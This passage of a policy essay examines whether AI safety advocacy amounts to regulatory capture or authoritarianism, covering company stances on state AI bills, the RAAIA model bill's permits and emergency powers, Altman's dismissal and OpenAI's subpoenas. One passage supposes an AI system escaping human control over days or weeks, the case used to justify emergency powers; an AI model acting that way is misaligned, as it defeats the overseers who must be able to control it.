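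The argument is that when a leading company warns the public its technology could be catastrophic, frightened legislators respond by requiring tests, audits or government permission before anyone can release a model. Much of the cost of complying is the same for a large company as for a small one. A cost of $20 million a year, for example, would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million. Small companies would give up or never start. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, might not be able to comply at all, because they can't control what happens to a model after its release. The company that gave the warning would then face fewer competitors.

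In March 2026 Sacks allowed that Anthropic might have ideological motives, but said that a permit system would still create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome", as MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes him. This argument is harder to refute than the claim that Anthropic planned such an outcome, because even sincere people can write rules that help big companies. By August he was warning of a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He also thought that voluntary standards could be a "Trojan horse" that would later become compulsory and disadvantage open models, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). The conservative broadcaster Erickson puts more weight on motive, arguing that Anthropic was spending its cash quickly as it prepared to sell shares, and wanted Washington to hold back its competitors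 before Meta's open models caught up.

Dario Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or models that cost less than a certain amount to train. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) sided with Amodei. Kahn observed that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow many rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model, so a few large companies would probably dominate AI with or without regulation. Amodei also thinks that the computing power AI requires tends to concentrate economic power.

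If the industry were using AI safety to capture its regulators, we would expect the biggest companies to support safety bills and small ones to oppose them. We would expect the bills to apply to start-ups as well as large companies. We would also expect the biggest companies to be happy for their employees to talk about extinction, because the resulting fear is supposed to lead to regulation.

### Which companies supported the safety bills?

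| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Some of the opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | thought the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs | opposed | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, Google |
| California SB 53 (2025) | supported | did not endorse | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | supported | supported | Chamber of Progress |

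Fortune (2024) reported that large technology companies, venture capitalists, start-ups and open-source groups opposed SB 1047. Most of the largest companies were against the bill, which suggests they did not think it would protect them. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, blamed effective altruists for the bill. He responded "EA just doing EA things" to a list of its supporters, some of which Tallinn had funded.

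SB 53 divided the industry in a similar way. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Encode, under its former name, Encode Justice, as a sponsor of the bill and Anthropic as a supporter. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill or demanded changes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they favoured "responsible regulation" but had not endorsed the bill when Anthropic did, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*.

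OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position on regulation in 2026. Both companies supported the Illinois bill, which added yearly outside audits to rules much like those in California and New York, the Daily Herald reported. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, asked legislators to reject the bill, according to Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Google and Amazon are major investors in Anthropic, so their trade group was lobbying against a law that would supposedly have made their investment more valuable.

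OpenAI's support had limits. It had earlier backed a different Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability for some catastrophic harms, according to Anintent, a technology site. In Massachusetts, OpenAI endorsed a milder version of a safety bill than Anthropic did. The version Anthropic supported required independent testing every six months and public reports on the results, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. The version OpenAI endorsed had none of these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

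This record counts against the idea that the whole industry was behind the bills. It is less useful for judging Anthropic, since a company that wanted to burden its rivals would also support strict rules. The exemptions for smaller companies are better evidence in Anthropic's favour, because they give up much of the advantage such a company would want. The super PACs also don't divide between large AI companies and start-ups, as Sacks's theory would predict. OpenAI's president paid for the same campaign against strict regulation as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in many AI start-ups.

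### The case of open-weight models

The capture argument is strongest for open-weight models. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text, at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model later that month. Within a week Axios reported that the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Both companies sell access to models whose weights they don't release, so restrictions on free alternatives would help them.

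An exemption for small companies does little for these rivals, since Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not small. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research, because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

Amodei's argument against open-weight models is reasonable, however. Once a developer has published a model, it can't withdraw access, repair the safeguards or stop anyone from misusing it. People in the funding network also held this view before they had a commercial interest in it. In 2017, when Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI had no commercial chatbot, Open Philanthropy questioned OpenAI's original plan to distribute AI widely, on the grounds that institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. The companies'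 commercial interests may have made them more confident in the argument, but did not produce it. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models, and the details of the rules he supports will show whether he means it.

### What can employees say about extinction?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has helped distribute Tallinn's money, makes the best argument against the capture theory. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, published interviews with AI company staff about existential risk, and most of those who agreed to speak had already left. Mowshowitz says that companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current employees from discussing the subject, mainly through social pressure but sometimes by refusing permission. He argues that if warnings of extinction were marketing, companies would not discourage the people most willing to give them.

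Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September fits this account. According to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), one employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", only in public. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he also gave up his shares. An engineer is unlikely to give up a fortune for a marketing campaign, especially two months before the company sells shares to the public.

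But two senior researchers backed Coxon publicly while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that more senior employees were more worried (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). So Anthropic's silence is far from complete. A company can also discourage blunt personal statements and still benefit from a careful official version of the same message.

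Analysts and former officials interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News, thought that the two companies were using the attention Coxon had attracted to present themselves as cautious leaders just as they needed new investors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk drew attention away from the military uses of AI, which already kill people. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had paused the training of its most advanced models.

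A slowdown could also benefit the companies that are ahead. The Irish Times reported that AI companies feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Antitrust law exists because agreements between competitors to hold back often harm everyone else, whatever reason the competitors give. That risk is a good argument for letting governments set the terms of any slowdown.

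### Did the movement speed up the race?

Other critics, including Timnit Gebru, accuse the movement of starting the race it now warns about. The Economist's leader in the Hindustan Times makes a milder version of the charge. Effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. By adding competitors, they probably made AI advance faster.

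Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, came out of effective altruism and now campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. She puts the chance of disaster at 50–60% and considers even a much smaller risk intolerable. In an interview with Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for taking a job at Anthropic and said that nobody serious about safety could work there.

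Elmore fears AI at least as much as the people she criticizes, and her main objection is about who decides how to deal with it. She wants elected governments to do so through diplomacy, and thinks that many safety researchers would prefer to keep AI a technical problem that they can handle in their own way. She also suspects that shareholders in Anthropic or OpenAI secretly hope their company will win and bring about a new world. She likens this to "a coup of everyone on Earth", which amounts to a charge of authoritarianism.

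Transformer reported that she has also accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient has obvious ties to Anthropic, but there are other possible explanations for the refusal. For instance, Luke Muehlhauser believed that quiet experts had achieved more than campaigners. Elmore's suspicion is still reasonable, and it will become more reasonable if Anthropic's staff are soon among the field's biggest donors. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. This may be sensible, but an employee with shares would also find it the easiest advice to accept.

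Anthropic's founders answer the charge by arguing that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for cautious people to be at the front, where they can do safety research on the most capable models and show that a responsible company can succeed. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei described the years since he left OpenAI as almost "a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. His main example was Anthropic's early work on interpretability, the study of why AI models behave as they do by looking inside them, which had no commercial value for the first four years.

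Every company can use this defence, which weakens it. Coxon told readers that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they thought nobody else would be as responsible. If people at several companies sincerely believe that about themselves, each company has a reason to speed up.

It is hard to know how much faster AI advanced as a result. The 2017 grant probably made little difference. OpenAI already had wealthy backers, and Google DeepMind predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's founding probably mattered more, because it gave OpenAI a strong competitor. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, partly to avoid setting off a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway. Some effective altruists complain that Anthropic's leaders led early investors and employees to believe the company would not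 push the frontier forward, and that it then did so with Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Karnofsky accepts that, other things being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Open Philanthropy had wanted a seat on OpenAI's board so that someone worried about safety would have influence at important moments. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to CSET, the Georgetown centre it funded, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana.

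Later accounts of Altman's removal mostly describe a loss of trust, although many people had assumed that effective altruists removed him because he was developing AI too quickly. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years. She said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the removal for OpenAI's new board. Its full report is not public, but according to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concern about product safety or the pace of development.

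Sutskever gave the most detailed testimony, in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. So the case against Altman came largely from inside the company and was mostly about his honesty.

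Safety was still relevant, however. Altman had tried to push Toner off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever also testified that when executives warned that the company would collapse without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. He said the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that Toner was the most supportive. This is the best evidence that the movement's ties affected the crisis, although it concerns events after the dismissal, not the reason for it.

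Altman's removal lasted five days. He returned after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. The directors had full legal authority over the company, but they could not use it against the wishes of its staff and its main source of money. This suggests that a few safety-minded directors are less able to control an AI company than some people expect and others fear.

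### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI began investigating whether rivals were backing its critics. It wanted to convert its business into a for-profit company, and Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a competitor, was suing to stop it. Several nonprofits also objected. OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding or coordinating with some of them, and used the lawsuit to demand documents, according to The San Francisco Standard's *OpenAI thinks its critics are funded by billionaires*.

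OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, while he was making dinner. OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for any communications between the group, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Calvin said none existed. NBC News later counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas.

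OpenAI had better reasons to be suspicious of another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which had helped write a California bill to block the conversion. The coalition did not name its funders. Its president, a self-employed lawyer in New York, had no record of political activity, did not appear on its website and rented his home from Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI complained to California's political ethics regulator that he might be a front. A founding member told The San Francisco Standard that the group stayed anonymous because its members were terrified of retaliation by OpenAI. The landlord's name doesn't show that Musk funded the coalition, but a group that tries to change state law should say who funds it.

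OpenAI has shown no public evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg funded Encode. The closest known connection to Musk is that the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders, received most of the money for its first grants from him in 2015. But Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, also said that the company wanted to expose funders who "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, was one such funder. Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes his fortune and publishes its grants, so OpenAI did not need a subpoena to find the connection. Tallinn had been funding work on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed, so his investment can't explain why he began, but Encode's critics can fairly mention it when the group and Anthropic support the same bill.

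## Were the AI bills these groups wrote authoritarian?

In 2024, one AI safety group published a model federal law that would have given officials very broad powers with weak checks, but no member of Congress introduced it. California's SB 1047, which critics often mention alongside it, was fairly ordinary regulation, and the governor vetoed it. The laws states have passed since are even milder.

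Neil Chilson attacked both bills in the Reason article *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, was once chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission and now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of new technology. He used "authoritarian" to mean coercive state power, and he blamed a "radical E.A. faction" willing to "blindly empower governments" to stop a threat he considers speculative.

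He was right that people from the movement were behind the federal proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (RAAIA). It came from Jason Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy. Green-Lowe, who edited the text, wrote that he had been "a rationalist and an effective altruist for the last 15 years".

### How RAAIA would have worked

The Center for AI Policy announced the bill in April 2024. In its *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risks of advanced AI, so the government must monitor it and be ready to step in quickly. The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would have chosen its administrator, subject to Senate approval.

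In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section. He wants strict regulation of advanced AI and liked much of the bill, so his objections carry extra weight.

The agency would have sorted AI systems by how dangerous they might be, at first partly by the number of operations used to train them. A system trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations faced no restrictions. Above that, developers had to register their training plans, test the system every month, and stop training if it scored 80% on any of several benchmarks. "High-concern" systems, which included anything at or very near the frontier, needed separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the finished model and its release. Developers had to apply again if they substantially changed the model.

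Three "AI judges", human officials appointed by the administrator, would have decided each application within 60 days. A rejected company could have appealed to a board inside the agency and then to the courts. The judges would have scored applications on many factors, including the applicant's reputation, and the bill left most of the standards to the agency. Mowshowitz worried that officials could use this discretion to deny Elon Musk a permit or to keep out newcomers. This is a better argument against the bill than several of Chilson's, because the agency could punish a critic by giving them a low score for reputation, without admitting the real reason.

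A permit system is not authoritarian in itself, since American companies already need federal approval to sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that RAAIA was an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, so the objection is serious for permits to release a model, but weaker for permits to run a data centre.

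### Chilson's charges and Green-Lowe's reply

In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe (2024) called the article "deeply misleading" and disputed its claims about weather forecasting, open-source software and emergency powers.

Chilson had written that the agency would govern AI systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models, which was right in substance but not literally true. The bill put them on a fast track, along with self-driving cars, fraud detection and search engines, so that a developer who needed a permit could apply with a form of less than two pages. Few weather models would have needed even the form. Google DeepMind trained its 2023 weather model, GraphCast, on 32 chips for about four weeks. At the chips' top speed, that comes to roughly 2 × 10²² operations, about a fiftieth of the level at which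 the bill imposed any duties.

Chilson claimed that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and confirm that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe replied that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators had to treat them fairly, which doesn't address the charge. According to Mowshowitz, knowing customers' real identities was one factor in scoring applications for a permit to hold a high-concern model. It was not a duty on every project, and officials could not reject an open model automatically. But by Mowshowitz's count, a freely downloadable model would fail five of the eight considerations for release outright, and he did not see how an official could approve one. Chilson was therefore wrong about how the rules worked, but roughly right about their effect on the most advanced open models.

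Chilson and Green-Lowe disagreed about how long the administrator could act alone under the bill's emergency powers. Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without anyone else's approval. Green-Lowe said the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Neither quoted the clause. Green-Lowe had edited the bill, so his figure is probably more accurate, but even by his account an unelected official could have shut down the industry for two months before any elected official had to agree.

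A presidential declaration would have let the agency go much further by suspending permits, seizing models, limiting access to hardware, ordering a general moratorium and taking "any other actions" within the scheme of the act that the administrator thought necessary against an imminent major risk. Chilson adds that the administrator could have destroyed equipment, had guards remove people from buildings and directed federal law enforcement officers. Green-Lowe's letter disputes none of this. The declaration would have expired after a year unless Congress extended it. That limit is stricter than the one on ordinary national emergencies, which a president can renew every year without a vote in Congress.

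Green-Lowe later made a reasonable case for having such powers. If an AI system were escaping from human control over days or weeks, a government with no plan might do too little while its lawyers argued, or it might panic and nationalise the whole industry. Green-Lowe therefore wanted a lawful response planned in advance. Mowshowitz argued similarly that a president who believed an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe would stop it regardless of the law, so the law might as well set out how. But a clause that permits "any other actions" specifies little in advance and leaves the government most of the discretion that a written law is supposed to remove.

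### What the letter left out

Green-Lowe's letter did not answer Chilson's charges about chips, Congress, the courts or money.

Chilson wrote that anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported a single covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. The bill did provide for tracking high-performance AI hardware. The Center seems to have later found the original duty too broad, because in its next draft, in 2025, it asked for reports only from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised chips in a quarter.

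Other offences carried severe penalties. Someone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit, or who defied an emergency order, would have faced 10 to 25 years in prison. For most of these violations, prosecutors would have had to prove that the person acted knowingly or deliberately. Using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit was a lesser crime, punishable by six months to a year in jail. Mowshowitz pointed out that the lighter penalty gave people a perverse incentive not to apply.

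Chilson also said that the bill would exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress strike down an agency's new rules. This was an exaggeration. The administrator could have skipped the usual 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect, but Congress could still have rejected the rule. The real problem was the clause on reissuing rejected rules. An agency normally can't reissue a rejected rule in substantially the same form, but under RAAIA a rule would have counted as different if a single important threshold or consequence changed by 20%. If Congress had struck down a rule for models above 10²⁴ operations, the agency could have issued it again for models above 1.2 × 10²⁴. To stop it, Congress would have had to pass another resolution and either get the signature of the president who had appointed the administrator or override a veto. Mowshowitz called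 this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

The courts would also have had less power than usual. When the agency made a definition or scoring rule stricter, a judge could weaken or overturn it only on "clear and convincing evidence" that the agency had exceeded its authority or that the change would pose no major security risk. It is very hard to prove that something poses no major risk. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *RTFB* confirmed Chilson's complaint about a "one-way ratchet", in which the agency could tighten its rules almost at will but had to justify loosening them. The commenter counted at least 50 measures in the bill with no precedent in federal law.

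Chilson's last charge was that the agency would fund itself with the fees and fines it collected. Fees alone are unremarkable, since the US patent office also funds itself with fees, and the bill exempted research, open-source projects and fast-track applications. Fines are more troubling, because an agency that keeps them has a reason to impose more. Green-Lowe did not deny that the bill worked this way.

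Chilson overstated the bill's reach and misdescribed some of its clauses, but he was right about its most important faults. The agency's powers were broad, and the drafters had deliberately made them hard to reduce.

### No sponsor, and then no money

The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, but nobody in Congress took up RAAIA. Senators introduced a narrower bill in December 2024, which did not pass. According to the center's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties wanted an office of 50 experts in the Commerce Department to review advanced models for safeguards against their use in weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Green-Lowe complained that the bill did nothing about AI systems that might act against human interests on their own.

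In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy published a second draft, *Model Legislation* (2025), that it hoped Republicans would like better. The draft based permits on audits by independent private firms. A small government office would check the audits and could block a model's release if they were inadequate. The draft kept the emergency powers. Green-Lowe wanted the government to be able to impose a pause in AI development, though he did not ask for one.

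By then the Center was almost out of money. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 in cash and was spending $133,000 a month, so it had enough for about five weeks. Donors had written six-figure cheques the year before, some after a single half-hour call, but in 2025 funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Alexander and the grantmaker JueYan Zhang all declined to help. The Center closed later that year.

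Grantmakers' political caution may have contributed, but some causes were internal. The Center had hired too quickly, and two of its founding members left early. One had lost interest for mostly private reasons, and Green-Lowe thought funders read far too much into that.

The refusals suggest that the funding network wasn't determined to pass RAAIA, since its largest grantmaker let the group that wrote the bill go out of business. But they don't show that the funders objected to the bill's powers. According to Green-Lowe, the funders said that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective route, or that they had heard doubts from third parties. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the Center more than once, so some of the movement's donors were willing to fund a group that openly campaigned for licensing and emergency powers.

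### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its co-sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which also campaigns for guaranteed income. Few people noticed the bill at first, but strong objections then spread across Twitter and Substack within about a week, according to Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* Part of the confusion arose because the text kept changing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had been amended six times by 5 June.

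The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ operations to train, a hundred times the computing power at which duties began under RAAIA. Scott Alexander noted in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, fell below this threshold. A company that planned to train a larger model had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. It could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

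Chilson conceded that the bill was milder than RAAIA but thought it could have "a similarly authoritarian effect". His main argument was that developers would have to prove to a hostile regulator that their product could never cause a disaster. The version he attacked asked for "reasonable assurance" of safety, which it defined as less than certainty. He also wrote that the regulator could block research proposals it disliked. That would be a licensing system, which SB 1047 did not create. Companies would have certified their own compliance. The proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have received those certificates and issued guidance, but companies would not have needed its approval to train or release anything. To punish a company, the state's attorney general would have had to sue, and a court would have decided what was "reasonable", as American courts do in negligence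 cases.

Some of Chilson's smaller claims were closer to the truth. The Division could have changed the computing threshold, though only from 2027, and the $100 million minimum would have stayed. Cloud companies would have had to be able to cut off a customer who was training a very large model, but the bill did not let officials operate this "kill switch" in the companies' place. He also warned of new emergency powers for the governor, but the bill only set up a committee to advise the governor on whether to declare an emergency under existing law.

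Critics had a stronger reason to worry about perjury. Executives had to sign the certificates under penalty of perjury, which is a felony in California. Many engineers would be nervous about swearing to the safety of a technology nobody fully understands.

### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener removed that penalty in August 2024, after Anthropic and others had asked for changes. He also dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave a few of its tasks to an existing state agency and a nine-member board. He replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the familiar standard from negligence law. The attorney general could no longer seek fines before a model had caused harm or become an imminent threat to public safety. Someone who adapted another company's model was not responsible for it unless they had spent at least $10 million on the changes.

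The amendments removed most of what Chilson had feared but won over few opponents. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known Stanford computer scientist, warned in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* that the bill would "cripple" academic research. Few academics would have had duties under it, because universities don't spend $100 million on a model. But academics depend on open models from companies such as Meta, which might have released fewer of them. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself, just as nobody bans electric motors because some machines are dangerous. This is a serious argument about good regulation, but it has little to do with authoritarianism. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz each collected signatures against the bill from more than a hundred start-ups, and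 several of California's Democrats in Congress opposed it.

The supporters were just as mixed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as well as Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members feared that AI would replace them. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also signed a letter supporting the bill. Both houses of the legislature passed it by large majorities.

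Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not a company used it for something risky. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. None of these objections was about excessive state power, and his worry about small models would have justified a broader law. Green-Lowe believed that pressure from California's members of Congress also influenced him.

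### The laws that did pass

Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the question. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended more openness from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents. The experts it lists include Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had said SB 1047 would make the world less safe, and Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

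SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, according to the definitions on Counsel Stack. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.0015% of Anthropic's yearly revenue.

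New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill. Its RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains that the attorney general and the state's homeland security division would have enforced it. Before the bill became law, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, dropping the ban and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The final version takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

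The three laws don't provide for any of the permits, chip registries, raids or emergency shutdowns that Chilson feared. The most intrusive requirement is for audits, and public companies already have to have their accounts audited. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now praises all three state laws as "harmonized approaches" in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* and wants Congress to build on them. OpenAI's support is good evidence that the laws aren't oppressive, though a sceptic could take it as a sign that they are too weak to matter.

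Congress could override all three with the draft Great American AI Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would keep their basic approach. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, says the bill provides for published safety plans, yearly audits and a public register of large developers.

### A test for authoritarian laws

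Nearly every law restricts somebody, so critics need a way to tell an authoritarian law from one that is merely strict, expensive or badly written. Five questions cover most of what people fear when they use the word about the state:

- **Scope:** Does the law define in advance whom it covers, or can officials extend it on their own?
- **Judicial review:** Can an ordinary court overturn a decision without unusual deference to the government?
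- **Expiry:** Do exceptional powers end unless elected legislators renew them?
- **Penalties:** Does prison await only people who knowingly do something dangerous?
- **Independence:** Would it be hard for a president or a single official to use the law against an opponent?

A law can do badly on one question and still be acceptable. It becomes authoritarian when officials can forbid or seize things and the usual ways to stop them are weak. This is how the two bills compare, with SB 1047 in the form that the legislature passed:

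| | RAAIA | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | From 10²⁴ operations; the agency could tighten its rules far more easily than loosen them | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100M; a state agency could change the computing threshold from 2027 |
| Judicial review | Courts could hear appeals but had to favour stricter rules | The attorney general had to win in an ordinary court |
| Expiry | President's emergency ended after a year without Congress; the administrator could act alone for a shorter time | No new emergency powers |
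| Penalties | Up to 25 years in prison for the worst violations | Mainly fines, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for repeat violations |
| Independence | The administrator appointed the judges, who could consider an applicant's reputation | The governor and legislative leaders chose the board; companies hired their own auditors |

RAAIA clearly fails on judicial review and independence. Its scope is doubtful because of the ratchet, and its harshest penalties are defensible only if one accepts that an unlicensed model could kill a great many people. It does best on expiry, because Congress had the final say after a year. Chilson was fair to call the bill as written authoritarian, though not everything he said about it was fair. SB 1047 passes all five tests. It might still have been a bad law for the reasons Ng or Newsom gave, but Chilson could call it authoritarian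 only by attributing to the Frontier Model Division powers it did not have.

RAAIA seems to assume that the people running the agency would share the concerns behind the bill. The officials who labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 would have had the same powers. An administration that disliked the company could have found fault with its reputation and refused it a permit. Anthropic would then have had to appeal to a board inside the same agency before it could go to a judge.

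The administration has since found other ways to control AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic gave officials an early look at a new model and worked with them to reduce its risks. *License to Model* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anyway, and describes this as the first use of such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

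If that description is accurate, the practice does worse than RAAIA on scope, because RAAIA at least had published thresholds. It may do worse on judicial review too, since Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court challenges to federal agencies. This partly supports Green-Lowe and Mowshowitz, who argued that a government will stop AI models with or without a law written for the purpose. But RAAIA would not have repealed the export control laws, so an administration could have used both sets of powers.

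## Would limiting advanced AI require surveillance or force?

To limit advanced AI worldwide, governments would have to track specialised chips for as long as the limit lasted, and probably threaten force against countries that refused to take part. Whether they would also have to monitor ordinary people depends mostly on how cheap dangerous AI becomes. Inspectors could monitor just the data centres if only a few companies with enormous ones can build it, but somebody would have to monitor homes if anyone can build it there.

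The state laws passed so far need none of this, and even RAAIA, with its emergency powers, would have applied only in the United States. But national rules can't satisfy people who think advanced AI could kill everyone, so critics have good reason to ask whether that view would eventually require surveillance or force in other countries.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot uninvent a technology once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck.

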